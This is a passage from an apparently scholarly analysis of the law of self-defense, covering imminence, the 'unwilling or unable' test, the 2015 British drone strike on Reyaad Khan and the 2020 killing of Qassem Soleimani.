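Still, the argument is more than an excuse. Suppose four attackers have agreed to bomb four railway stations three weeks from now. They meet once to collect their detonators and then scatter to separate cities, where nobody expects to find them again. A rule that made the state wait three weeks would protect only the bombers. The state is losing its chance to stop them because the attack is going forward. Scattering is a step in the plan, so evidence that the chance is ending is also evidence that the attack is coming.

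The planner on the mountain road is different. The state's chance to kill him without harming others ends tomorrow because he is moving to town for the winter, which he would do even if he had given up bombing. Striking tonight would be safer for his neighbors and easier for the drone's operators, but his move doesn't change the date or likelihood of his next attack. The state also has other ways to stop the attack later, such as arresting his recruits when they arrive. Holder's wording made it easy to confuse losing track of a man with losing the ability to defend a city. Governments can also be wrong about which chance is the last, since they may well find the man again.

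Asking what would close a state's window to act is therefore useful, but it cannot settle every case. At Osirak, the event that would have closed Israel's window was a real step toward a possible weapon, but it was not evidence that Iraq had decided to attack.

Oakley would answer that the date of an attack should not matter if the attack is certain and only action now can stop it. That is hard to refute in principle, but a distant attack is almost never certain, because the attackers have more time to quarrel, lose their nerve or be arrested. The nearness of an attack is valuable evidence that it will happen, and a government that gives up this evidence ought to replace it with something at least as good. Brandis's requirement that the attacker be "clearly committed" is a reasonable replacement, but Bethlehem's "probability of an attack" is a weak one, even with his footnote about intention.

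A closing window can show that a state need not wait any longer for an attack it has already shown to be coming, but it cannot help show that the attack is coming. Principle 8 lets states use it for both purposes, because they weigh it together with the probability and immediacy of the attack. If the other evidence would not convince anyone that an attack is coming, the closing window shows only how convenient it is to strike now.

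## The unwilling or unable test for strikes on another state's territory

A man who plans bombings may be travelling through a country that has attacked nobody. Even if his next bombing were imminent on every definition, that would settle only when the state he threatens may use force. Whether it may strike him in that country is a separate question, because the missile would land on the territory of a government that did not send him and may never have heard of him. A single drone strike usually raises both questions, and governments tend to answer them together.

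Deeks (2013) gives an example that separates the unwilling or unable test from the question of imminence. Suppose Israel wants to attack members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, inside Turkey. Israel has fought Hezbollah for decades and might claim that it need not wait for a new attack. But it is not at war with Turkey, and Turkey did not launch Hezbollah's attacks. Deeks argues that Israel would need Turkey's consent, or would have to conclude that Turkey was "unwilling or unable" to suppress the threat.

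### How the reasoning goes

Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, wrote the fullest defense of the test. She considers a state that has been attacked by an armed group based in another state and concludes that the group will attack again unless stopped by force. If the attacker were a state, that conclusion would largely settle whether force was necessary, because the force would fall on the state responsible. Here it would fall on the host state, so the victim must also ask whether the host will deal with the group itself. If the host is willing and able to do so, force is unnecessary and the victim may not use it. If the host is unwilling or unable, the victim may use as much force on its territory as it takes to suppress the group.

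To avoid the dispute over imminence, Deeks assumed that the group had already committed an armed attack and was poised to commit more. Applying the test to a group that has not yet attacked goes beyond her argument.

Ashley Deeks traced the unwilling or unable test to the law of neutrality, which governs how warring states treat countries that stay out of a war. A neutral must not let either side use its territory as a base, and if it fails to prevent this, the other side may attack the enemy there. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that if a neighbor let a beaten enemy recover on his soil for a fresh attack, the victim could pursue the enemy there. A neutral only has to use the means it has, so a weak neutral that tries and fails breaks no rule, but the warring state may still enter.

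Deeks counts the *Caroline* as an early case of the same reasoning applied to an armed group. Britain claimed that the United States could not or would not control the rebels on its side of the Niagara, and the United States answered that it was enforcing its neutrality law. If Forcese is right that the rebels were already attacking Canada, the raid is a better precedent for striking on another state's territory than for striking before an attack begins.

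*Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris in 2011, argued that neutrality law gives the test normative support but not legal support. Deeks had conceded a similar point, having found no case in which a state clearly claimed to follow the test out of legal obligation, though she found none rejecting it either. Customary law requires *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, so two centuries of practice alone would not make the test custom.

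### What the victim has to check

Deeks's main complaint was that governments recited the phrase without explaining what it required. She collected thirty-nine incidents from nearly two centuries and drew six considerations from what the intervening states had offered in their own defense. The victim should:

- seek the host's consent or a joint operation before acting alone
- weigh how serious the threat from the group is
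- ask the host to act, and give it reasonable time
- assess how far the host controls the area, and what its forces can do
- judge whether the host's own plan would work
- take account of past dealings with the host

Control of territory is the easiest of these factors for outsiders to verify. When American troops entered Cambodia in 1970 to attack North Vietnamese bases, Washington argued that the North Vietnamese had driven Cambodian officials out of much of the border area. Cambodia's Prince Sihanouk had admitted that he could not remove them. Turkey made a similar argument in 1996 for its operations against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, which Baghdad did not control.

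Russia's bombing of Georgia's Pankisi Gorge in 2002 was a more doubtful case. Russia claimed that Georgia could not stop Chechen fighters there. Georgia replied that it was restoring order, and the United States had begun a program to train Georgian forces that spring. The United States, which uses the test itself, criticized the Russian strikes.

Deeks allowed an exception if asking the host to act would be futile or might lead it to warn the group. American officials suggested that they had not told Pakistan in advance about the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 because they feared compromising it, and Pakistan protested against an "unauthorized unilateral action". The exception is sensible, but it waives the request in the cases where the host is most likely to object. Deeks also admitted that her method favored victims, since it relied mostly on the explanations of states strong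 enough to intervene.

### The letters on Syria

The most prominent official use of the test was in September 2014. Islamic State, the armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, was attacking Iraq from bases in Syria. Iraq asked the United States to lead a campaign against those bases, but Syria had not consented.

Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the United Nations, set out the legal basis for strikes in Syria in a letter dated 23 September 2014. She wrote that states must be able to defend themselves when the host government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks". She added that Syria had shown that it "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". Most of the letter concerned the collective self-defense of Iraq, which was already under attack, so the United States did not need a theory of imminence for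 that part.

In her last substantive sentence, Power reported that American forces had also struck the Khorasan Group, al-Qaeda members in Syria, because of the terrorist danger they posed to the United States and friendly countries. She did not allege that they had carried out an attack, give a date for an attack or explain separately why Syria could not deal with the group.

Canada and Australia used similar wording in their 2015 letters. *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2017) compares the letters and finds that other coalition members were more careful. France reported in September 2015 that it was responding to attacks by the group "from the territory of the Syrian Arab Republic", but made no claim about what the Syrian government could or would do.

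After Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris that November, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2249, which called on states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law", in the areas that the group controlled. The Council did not authorize force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter or endorse any claim of self-defense. Britain nevertheless relied on the resolution in its 3 December letter reporting strikes in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron had twice used the unwilling or unable formula in public the month before, but the letter did not include it.

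A week later, Germany gave a narrower justification. It argued that states could act without the Syrian government's consent in the part of Syria that Islamic State had occupied, because the government "does not at this time exercise effective control" over it. Belgium followed this approach in June 2016. The German version depends on who controls the territory, which other governments can check on a map. It would not cover a few plotters hiding in a government-controlled city, whereas the American version could.

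Syria objected to the British letter in a reply dated 29 December 2015. Its ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, wrote that Syria was the main victim of the terrorists, was fighting them and was ready to cooperate with anyone who coordinated with it, as Russia had. He argued that Article 51 requires an ongoing aggression and that Resolution 2249 did not authorize force. He also called intervention in Syria at another government's request a dangerous precedent.

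Ja'afari's offer to cooperate weakens the claim that Syria was unwilling. The Western governments did not want to work with President Bashar al-Assad, but the test is whether the host state will suppress the group, and a government they rejected as a partner may still have been willing to do so. The claim that Syria was *unable* had much better support, because the government had plainly lost the territory.

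### A host that has attacked no one

Dire Tladi's objection to Bethlehem's principles applies here too, because the strikes hit a state that has done nothing to deserve them. Just Security reports a complaint that supporters of the American view have never explained what happens to the host state's right not to have force used on its territory, or to its right of self-defense. If the strike is lawful, the host presumably may not shoot down the aircraft, so it loses the right to defend its airspace even though it has attacked nobody.

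An unwilling host, which could stop the group but chooses not to, is at fault, and Ohlin (2022) thinks this culpability can justify the intrusion. A host that is unable to stop the group is not culpable. Ohlin suggests that such a case may be a rare true conflict of rights, in which neither state's claim legally outweighs the other's. If he is right, the victim may be free to strike, and the host may be equally free to resist.

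Brunnée and Toope argue that a government willing but unable to stop an armed group cannot comply with the test, because it must either consent to foreign force or suffer it. They add that in practice the test singles out states of the global South. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), expects the problem to grow if armed groups acquire weapons that use artificial intelligence, which the poorest countries will be least able to counter. She would therefore drop "unable" from the test.

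A ban on these strikes would protect weak host states at the expense of the people being attacked from their territory. Deeks considered a similar rule, under which a host that made a good-faith effort to stop the attacks would be immune from force, however ineffective the effort was. She expected victim states to ignore any rule that left them to absorb attacks. Her prediction does not show that the strikes are lawful, but it is a fair reason to doubt that states would obey a ban.

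### Whose attack is it?

Opponents of the test also argue that self-defense requires an attack for which the host state is legally responsible. They rely on *Nicaragua*, where the International Court of Justice found that arming rebels did not amount to an armed attack. As Brunnée and Toope describe the older law, a state that failed to restrain a group on its soil was responsible for that failure, and the victim state could respond with measures short of force. Even in their 2001 reports on operations in Afghanistan, the United States and Britain stressed the Taliban government's support for al-Qaeda and did not use the words "unwilling or unable".

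Supporters reply that Article 51 does not specify who must commit the armed attack, while Article 2(4) refers to states. The Security Council also recognized the right of self-defense the day after the September 2001 attacks, which an armed group had carried out. Brunnée and Toope largely accept this. They think it is now widely agreed that an armed group can commit an armed attack, and they concede that the Court's demand for proof of state control may be unreasonably strict. But they deny that this is enough to justify force against the host state.

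Jinks (2022) argues that every claim of self-defense under the Charter asserts a right to act on another state's territory without its consent, whether or not the attack is attributable to that state. This seems to overlook that the state that loses its protection is ordinarily the one that attacked. A right to fight a non-state group does not by itself explain why the host state must accept force on its territory. The explanation has to come from necessity, so the argument again depends on how well the victim state has judged the host state's willingness and ability to stop the group.

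### Who decides that a host is unwilling

The victim state decides, at least at first, whether the other state is unwilling or unable to stop the threat. Deeks accepted this and noted that the Security Council can review the decision afterward. She also acknowledged the danger her critics describe, writing that a claim of unwillingness is easy to make, relatively hard to disprove and useful for hiding other motives.

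Brunnée and Toope quote Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, on why the United States did not plead self-defense during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He feared that a broad version of anticipatory self-defense would leave the decision to each state and would not be "subject to intelligent criticism". Brunnée and Toope see the same defect in the unwilling or unable test.

Lubell, whom they quote, replies that the test adds a restriction, because a state that already has a right of self-defense against a group must also show that the host will not act. This describes the logic correctly, and Brunnée and Toope agree that the test belongs under necessity. But the restriction only constrains states if someone can tell whether they have met it. Deeks's requirement to ask the host first helps, because it leaves a record of the request, the answer and the time allowed. Without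 such a record, other governments have only the victim state's word that the host will not act.

### When the two relaxations combine

Suppose an armed group has carried out two bombings and is recruiting for a third. It is based in a remote valley that the local police rarely enter. Nobody knows the date or target of the next attack.

A state that accepts the unwilling or unable test but reads imminence strictly could strike a group on another state's territory only once another attack was close or under way. A state that judges imminence by context but rejects the test could decide much earlier that it had a right to act, but it would still need the host state's permission. Only a state that accepts the test and judges imminence by context could bomb a country that has attacked no one to stop an attack with no known date. It would not have to ask the host first if it feared that asking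 would leak its plans.

Meeting either the imminence requirement or the unwilling or unable test can also make the other easier to meet. Deeks ties the time a host state should get to act to the imminence of the threat, so a loose finding of imminence shortens that time. A host that cannot make arrests leaves the victim state with fewer opportunities to stop the plot, and under Bethlehem's Principle 8 the lack of later opportunities counts toward imminence. The absence of police where the plotters are based therefore helps to prove both conditions.

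The risk of error also grows when a strike depends on two judgments. If a government is 80 percent confident that an attack is coming and 80 percent confident that the host state will not prevent it, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are right is 64 percent. More than a third of such strikes would therefore fail at least one condition.

The Chatham House Principles address part of this danger by reserving strikes on another state's territory for extreme emergencies. Power's sentence on the Khorasan Group shows how little a government may disclose when it relies on both a looser imminence requirement and the unwilling or unable test.

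### Why the test does not reach a state's own weapons program

The test does not justify destroying another state's reactor, missile factory or laboratory. Any government could be called "unwilling" to give up a weapon it wants. A host state's unwillingness to stop an armed group matters only because the group has already attacked or is about to. Without such a group, there is no attack to respond to, only a state arming itself, which is generally lawful under *Nicaragua*.

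When the threat comes from a state, Deeks applies the ordinary rules of necessity, which require the victim to face an imminent attack or a repeat of one it has just suffered. A rival's refusal to negotiate may help show that peaceful measures have failed, but it does not show that the rival will attack.

When a state sends an armed group to fight, the group's attack may count as the state's own. The victim can then claim self-defense against that state directly, without relying on the unwilling or unable test. The victim's response must still be necessary to stop those attacks, so raids by a proxy militia would not normally justify bombing an unrelated weapons program. If a government were about to hand a bomb to such a militia, the victim would still have to show that an attack with the bomb was imminent.

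## The British drone strike on Reyaad Khan in 2015

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force crew fired a Hellfire missile from a Reaper drone at a vehicle near Raqqa, Islamic State's de facto capital in Syria. The missile killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had appeared in one of the group's recruitment videos. It also killed Ruhul Amin, another Briton, and Abu Ayman al-Belgiki, a Belgian, who were travelling with him. The crew sat in a ground control station, according to *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Britain had used armed drones in Afghanistan and Iraq, but never against a terrorist suspect outside a military campaign it had joined.

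Parliament had not approved force in Syria. In August 2013 the House of Commons defeated a motion on possible strikes against President Assad's forces. In September 2014 it approved air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, in a motion that said it "does not endorse UK air strikes in Syria". A British government does not legally need a vote to use force, but by a recent convention it lets the Commons debate first except in an emergency. Prime Minister David Cameron relied on that exception and told the Commons about the strike when it returned from its summer recess on 7 September.

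### Two grounds on one day

Cameron said that Khan had been recruiting sympathizers and directing attacks in Britain, including plots against public commemorations that summer, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Syria* (2015). He placed the plots in a longer run of "actual and foiled attempts" against Britain and its allies. He argued that Britain had no other way to stop Khan, because it had no government to work with in that part of Syria and no troops there to detain him, and nothing suggested that he would leave. He gave the individual self-defense of the United Kingdom as the legal basis for the strike. He called it "a new departure" and insisted that it was "not part of coalition military action against ISIL [Islamic State] in Syria".

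Cameron did not use the word "imminent" in his prepared statement. Matthew Rycroft, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, used it the same day when he reported the strike to the Security Council in *Letter dated 7 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015), describing the target as "actively engaged in planning and directing imminent armed attacks against the United Kingdom". He also gave a ground that Cameron had not mentioned, arguing that action against Islamic State in Syria was lawful in the collective self-defense of Iraq because the group was engaged in "an ongoing armed attack against Iraq".

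The second ground, collective self-defense of Iraq, almost removes the question of imminence. Islamic State had been attacking Iraq since 2014 and Iraq had asked other states for help, so Britain did not need to predict an attack. Even lawyers who read Article 51 as allowing force only after an attack has begun could accept this argument, if they also accepted that an armed group can commit an armed attack and that Britain could act in Syria without Syrian consent.

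Britain would still have to show that killing Khan was necessary to end the attack on *Iraq*, and little of the public evidence bears on that point. Most of it describes Khan urging people in the West, from Syria, to carry out killings there. In a later memorandum, the government argued that necessary and proportionate action against members of Islamic State in Syria was lawful in defense of Iraq, and concluded that the strike on Khan was "therefore also lawful". It did not explain how his death helped Iraq. This reasoning comes close to treating membership in Islamic State as enough to justify the strike. That idea is familiar in the *jus in bello*, but it doesn't settle whether a state may resort to force in the first place.

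The two accounts started a public row, as the blog Head of Legal reported that month. The Joint Committee saw nothing wrong with relying on both kinds of self-defense at once, but found a "direct contradiction" over whether the strike belonged to the campaign to protect Iraq. Sir David Omand, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told the committee that he took Rycroft's letter as the formal position and Cameron's speech as a political one. The committee thought Cameron was trying to show that he had respected the convention on consulting the Commons. That seems right, because the Commons had expressly declined to extend the Iraq campaign to Syria, and he would have been relying on that campaign if he had defended the strike as part of it.

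Government lawyers had a reason to describe the strike as part of an armed conflict. A British court can try a British citizen for murder abroad, and a soldier's usual defense, combatant immunity, is available only in an armed conflict. In October 2015 the lawyers replied to Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, and Baroness Jones, a Green peer, who were threatening to challenge the government in court. The lawyers wrote that it was "fundamentally mistaken" to think that the strike had taken place outside an armed conflict.

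### The Joint Committee's questions about imminence

In November 2015 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Harriet Harman, asked the government what it understood "imminent" to mean. In a four-page memorandum, the government argued that Khan had both the intent and the capability to attack, and that an attack "could have become a reality at any moment and without warning". It concluded that he met the legal test of an imminent armed attack. It also claimed that the whole of Islamic State's campaign amounted to an armed attack on the United Kingdom. On that view, Khan's next plot was part of an attack that had already begun, so its timing mattered less.

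The committee reasonably accepted the claim, since a gunman had killed thirty British tourists on a Tunisian beach in June. But it asked how serious terrorist violence had to be to count as an armed attack. Cameron had cited at least six plots that the police and security services had stopped in a year, and several witnesses doubted that foiled plots were serious enough.

Ministers were no more precise in person. Jeremy Wright, the attorney general, told another committee that the *Caroline* belonged to a time when one could judge imminence by the number of troops on the horizon. But the *Caroline* was supplying rebels, so the case resembles Khan's more than Wright supposed. When an MP asked Michael Fallon, the defense secretary, whether an ongoing threat from a particular terrorist counted as imminent all the time, Fallon doubted that there could be "a hard and fast rule". Harman suggested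 that a man could be an ongoing imminent threat because of what he had done in the past. Fallon replied that an imminent threat "may exist for some period of time, absolutely".

In January 2016 the government gave a better answer to a written question. It said it would consider the nature and immediacy of the threat to Britain, the likelihood of an attack, the harm an attack would do, and whether Britain could prevent it without force. These factors are close to Bethlehem's list, which Wright publicly endorsed a year later, but they omit the pattern of past attacks. Considering whether any peaceful means would work is also stricter than considering, as Bethlehem does, whether there would be later opportunities to act.

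The committee reported in May 2016. It accepted that the strike was part of the armed conflict in Iraq and Syria, and that "imminence" needed some flexibility when a terrorist could launch an attack from the other side of the world. However, it found that Britain did have a policy of killing terrorist suspects outside armed conflict as a last resort. Fallon had testified that "there is no policy of targeted killing", but he had also given the example of bombing a camp in Libya to prevent a massacre.

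The committee asked the government how close preparation must be to the attack, whether planning is enough, and whether a man who has directed attacks becomes "permanently imminent". It noted that senior ministers had apparently authorized the strike in May, up to three months before the drone crew fired. It warned that a loose reading of imminence could make "any member of ISIL/Da'esh anywhere" a legitimate target.

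Some of its support for a flexible reading of imminence was weak. It found implicit backing in Security Council Resolution 2249, but the Council adopted that resolution three months after the strike, and the resolution endorsed no claim of self-defense.

### The government's reply

In its October 2016 reply, the government argued that it would seldom know "exactly where, when and how, an attack will take place", so it could not assess imminence "solely on temporal factors". Lord Goldsmith and Bethlehem had allowed only for an unknown place or form of attack. By adding "when", the government echoed the 2002 American strategy and removed one of the more visible differences between the British and American positions, although Britain still required an attack to be imminent.

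Reprieve's *UK Government Adopts US Principles on Secret Drone War* (2016), a press release from a legal charity, objected to a different passage, in which the government claimed a right to act without specific evidence of where an attack would happen. American officials had taken that wording from Goldsmith by way of Bethlehem, so on this point the US had borrowed from Britain, the reverse of what Reprieve claimed.

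The government declined to tell the Joint Committee what law would govern a strike outside armed conflict, calling the question "hypothetical". It is hard to see it that way, because the committee asked the question in response to a speech in which Cameron promised to act against threats from "Libya, from Syria or from anywhere else". The committee found the government's response unsatisfactory, and a writer for Just Security thought the government had also failed to give a satisfactory answer on imminence.

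### What the Intelligence and Security Committee could see

The members of the Joint Committee had no security clearance, so they left the evidence against Khan to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the spy agencies. That committee's report, *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), is the best public source on the threat, though Cameron had set narrow terms for the inquiry. The committee questioned the agencies and read two assessments by MI5, the domestic security service, along with 25 of the intelligence reports behind them. The government refused to show it the submissions on which ministers had based their decision, including the central one, sent to the foreign secretary on 1 April 2015, or material on targeting and the risk to bystanders. The committee called the failure to provide relevant documents "profoundly disappointing".

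Readers of the report see even less. The committee finished it in December 2016 and received the government's final requests for deletions in April 2017, days before Theresa May announced an early election. The committee accepted every deletion, without contesting them as it usually does, so that it could publish before Parliament dissolved. Asterisks replace both MI5 assessments and almost all the examples of plots.

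The committee was "in no doubt" that Khan posed a very serious threat. Over nine months he and another British member of Islamic State, Junaid Hussain, had encouraged people in several countries to carry out attacks, sending them instructions for homemade bombs and suggesting targets. Government analysts called Khan a "significant, ongoing and imminent threat", applying "imminent" to a person rather than to a particular attack, as American officials had done with al-Qaeda's leaders.

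When Cameron announced the strike, Harman asked him whether Khan was an ongoing threat or was plotting a specific act. The closest thing to an answer is the committee's finding that the question of imminence appeared to center "not on one specific attack about to take place but on a broader concern". The agencies had gaps in their coverage of Khan and feared missing a plot. They told the committee that "at any day, there could be something that was happening beyond our reach".

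That fear was reasonable, since Khan could quickly recruit a stranger and give him a target. But it makes the imminence of an attack depend on what GCHQ could intercept. If the agencies had been able to read all of Khan's messages, no attack would have been imminent on this reasoning, even if he had sent the same instructions to the same people. The gaps in interception are evidence that force was necessary, because the police could not be relied on to stop every plot, but they are little help in judging whether an attack was near.

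The evidence of necessity was also mixed. The British government had no dealings with Assad's, which had no reach into Raqqa, and the agencies thought Khan very unlikely to leave. But MI5 wrote in July 2015 that every attack so far had been disrupted, and that watching Khan had exposed many extremists around the world. In March, analysts had advised that killing only one of Khan and Hussain would not significantly disrupt their plotting. The July assessment no longer linked the effect of killing one to killing the other, and the committee saw no explanation for the change. An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan's death. Five months later the agencies described the effect on the network as "immediate and serious", but they could not easily separate the effects of the two deaths.

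### The strike under three standards

Webster's test is the hardest for Britain to meet. Ministers received a submission in April, apparently agreed to act in May and waited until late August for a good opportunity, so they had months to deliberate. The government can argue that the need to act arose again each day, but a need that recurs for months is not "instant". Britain has a stronger case on "no choice of means", because nobody could have arrested Khan in Raqqa.

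The Chatham House Principles would allow self-defense against an attack whose date is unknown, and on the government's account Khan had the required intention and means. It is doubtful that the strike met two other conditions. The threatened attack must be large in scale, but some of the people Khan encouraged may have been capable only of a stabbing or a single crude bomb. Further delay must also leave the state unable to defend itself effectively, but Britain had stopped each plot it knew of, and nothing public suggests that its chance of doing so was running out in August. The Principles were written for a single attack with a last chance to stop it, while Khan produced a stream of small plots, any of which the agencies might miss. On the public facts the strike probably fails this test, though an undisclosed plot that was days from being carried out could change that.

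Bethlehem's five considerations favor the government much more. Khan's attacks formed a concerted pattern, another one was likely, and Bethlehem counted planners among the attackers. Firing a missile at a vehicle might also have been the opportunity to strike that put bystanders at the least risk. Cameron reported no civilian casualties and described both of Khan's companions as fighters, but the Intelligence and Security Committee could not examine how the military had assessed the passengers. The government's case is weakest on immediacy, but Bethlehem's principles allow the other considerations to outweigh it, so the strike probably meets his standard.

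The public facts therefore lead to a different answer under each standard. To resolve this difference, we would need evidence of whether, on 21 August, somebody in a particular plot already had a target and was preparing to act. Better evidence about Khan's character or hostility would not resolve it.

### After the inquiries

In December 2015 the Commons voted to extend air strikes to Syria, which ended the dispute over parliamentary authority there. Lucas and Jones never brought their case, so no court ruled on the strike. Rights and Security International's *Limited accountability* (2017) argued that the Intelligence and Security Committee's report mostly showed how little the committee could oversee the policy.

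May answered the committee in a written statement in December 2017, recalling that Cameron had presented the strike as "an act of UK self-defence" (Parallel Parliament, 2017). The APPG on Drones, a cross-party group of parliamentarians, was still asking in *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (2018) whether Britain had a policy of targeted killing. In January 2020 an officer of the group complained in the House of Lords that the government too often used a standard answer "to close down discussion" (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

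The clearest later statement of policy was Wright's 2017 speech endorsing Bethlehem's list. Neither the April 2015 submission nor the attorney general's advice appears to have become public by October 2026. The submission would show whether ministers knew of a specific attack, and the advice would show whether Wright thought they needed to, or whether the war in Iraq was enough to justify the strike.

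## The killing of Qassem Soleimani in 2020

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a serving Iranian general, at Baghdad's airport, although Iraq's government was an American partner. Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that operates abroad and arms and trains allied militias. Britain's 2015 strike, by contrast, had killed a member of an armed group in a part of Syria that the Syrian government no longer controlled. President Trump said that killing Soleimani had stopped an imminent attack. Five days after the drone strike, his ambassador told the Security Council that it was a response to attacks that had already happened.

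### From Kirkuk to Baghdad airport

In late 2019 more than 5,000 American troops were in Iraq with its government's consent, helping to fight Islamic State. Militias that the Quds Force supported had been firing rockets at bases where the Americans served. The Pentagon's press secretary counted 11 attacks on American forces in Iraq since October (Farah, 2020, *Statement on Hill Briefing*). On 27 December rockets hit the K-1 base in Kirkuk, killing an American contractor and wounding four American service members.

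The United States blamed Kata'ib Hezbollah, one of the militias, and two days later bombed five of its sites in Iraq and Syria. Agnès Callamard, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, cites 24 deaths in her 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council. On 31 December the militia and its allies led a demonstration at the American embassy in Baghdad that turned violent and badly damaged embassy property.

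On 3 January (2 January in Washington), the drone hit Soleimani's convoy outside the airport, killing ten people. One was Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the founder of Kata'ib Hezbollah and deputy head of the Popular Mobilization Forces, militias that Iraq had made part of its armed forces in 2016. According to press reports that Callamard cites, American forces tried and failed to kill another Quds Force commander in Yemen the same night.

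Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases on 8 January, injuring more than 100 American troops but killing none. Iranian missile operators also shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, apparently by mistake, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had "concluded" its response, and Trump did not order further strikes in reply.

### How the explanation changed

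American officials explained the strike to several audiences over the next two months. The U.S. Department of Defense published its *Statement by the Department of Defense* on the night of the strike, and Trump spoke the next day, according to the Texas television station KHOU. Ambassador Kelly Craft set out the international legal case in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). The White House's report to Congress, *Notice on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, is dated 31 January, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released it in mid-February. The Pentagon's general counsel, Ney (2020), gave the fullest defense in March in a law school speech, *Legal Considerations Related to the U.S. Air Strike Against Qassem Soleimani*.

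| Date in 2020 | Speaker and audience | Reason for the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | U.S. Department of Defense, to the press | Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for attacks, and the aim was "deterring future Iranian attack plans" |
| 3 January | Trump, to the public (KHOU) | Soleimani was planning "imminent and sinister attacks" |
| 8 January | Craft, to the Security Council (U.S. Mission to the United Nations) | "an escalating series of armed attacks in recent months", and the need to deter more |
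| 31 January | White House, to Congress | self-defense was "justified sufficiently by the series of attacks" before the strike |
| 4 March | Ney, to law students | whether another attack was imminent is "a red herring" |

Officials mentioned past attacks from the start, but their emphasis shifted from an imminent attack to the past ones. The Pentagon's first statement blamed Soleimani for the Kirkuk rockets, and *Senior DOD Official Describes Rationale for Attack on Quds Force Commander* (Vergun, 2020) reported on 3 January that, at a briefing, a senior defense official had called him "directly responsible" for attacks on Americans. Trump claimed that "we caught him in the act and terminated him", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also spoke of an imminent attack. By the end of January, the future attack appeared only in a subordinate clause, "Although the threat of further attack existed".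 Craft's letter did not use the word "imminent" or name Soleimani, referring only to "leadership elements" of the Quds Force.

### Did the earlier attacks justify the strike?

If Iran had already attacked the United States as part of a continuing campaign, the United States did not have to show that a first attack was imminent, even on the strict reading of Article 51. But it did have to show that the earlier incidents amounted to an armed attack by Iran, and that killing Soleimani was a way to stop further attacks.

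Craft's list mixed serious incidents with minor ones. In June 2019 Iran had shot down an American surveillance drone, which was over international waters according to the United States and in Iranian airspace according to Iran. In July an Iranian drone had approached the warship USS *Boxer*, an approach that Craft herself called a "threat". She also cited attacks on merchant ships and on Saudi Arabia, but the United States was not the victim of these. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a state may use force on another's behalf only if the victim asks for help, and Callamard found that no victim had asked. The American case therefore depended mainly on the rockets that militias had fired in Iraq.

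Craft wrote that the Quds Force "backed" the militias, which under *Nicaragua* is not enough to make their attacks Iran's own. Callamard found no claim that Iran had "overall control" of them, the test that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used. That test is easier to meet than the "effective control" that the ICJ requires. The White House made a stronger claim to Congress, which was not in the letter that other governments would read. It said that Iran was "conducting and directing attacks" and that Soleimani had in some cases directed the militias. If a serving general ordered the rocket fire, it becomes much easier to attribute to Iran.

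The rocket attacks were also small. To count them as an armed attack, the United States needed the *accumulation of events* argument, which treats a series of minor attacks by the same attacker as one larger attack. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ considered whether the incidents together amounted to an armed attack. It found that they did not, which suggests that a worse series could. The Leiden experts and Bethlehem also accepted the argument when armed groups carry out the attacks.

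Callamard saw only "separate and distinct attacks, not necessarily escalating". That seems right about the June and July incidents, which had little in common with each other or with the rockets, but too strict about the militias' campaign. Ney listed rocket fire on three sites between 9 November and 9 December, followed by the fatal attack on a fourth on 27 December. If the same commanders were behind all of these attacks, treating each one as a closed incident would let an attacker avoid a response in self-defense by pausing after each one.

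The harder question is whether the strike was defense or an unlawful reprisal. Just Security's *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations*, which Callamard quotes, argued that once an attack is clearly over, the victim must rely on diplomacy and the Security Council unless another attack is imminent. The United States had already responded to the contractor's death with the bombing of 29 December, which Craft described as an "immediate response". The only new incident between that bombing and Soleimani's death was the violence at the embassy.

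Ney answered that attacks were "highly likely to continue" unless the United States used force to restore deterrence. Deterrence is an awkward purpose for self-defense, because punishment is usually meant to deter too. Trump made the strike sound like punishment when he posted on 4 January, "They attacked us, & we hit back". Killing the man who runs a campaign can also weaken it directly, and Craft gave this as a second aim when she wrote of degrading the militias' ability to attack. This is the better argument, but it works only if more attacks were coming and Soleimani was important to carrying them out.

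The White House's version left that condition out. Read literally, it allowed force in response to the earlier attacks regardless of what Iran would do next, which amounts to a right of reprisal. Iran could have used the same formula to justify its missile strikes, so a government that accepts it would have trouble condemning them. Iran's Mission to the United Nations claimed self-defense in its *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), and Callamard noted that Iran, too, relied on a past attack and alleged no imminent one. Iran had no problem of attribution, since nobody doubted who had killed Soleimani. Callamard found both the American and the Iranian strikes unlawful.

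Ney's version is easier to defend because he added that attacks "were expected to occur again" and that the response had to be necessary and proportionate. But that expectation again raises the question of what evidence the United States had about the next attack, which it seemed to have avoided by dropping the word "imminent".

### Evidence of the next attack

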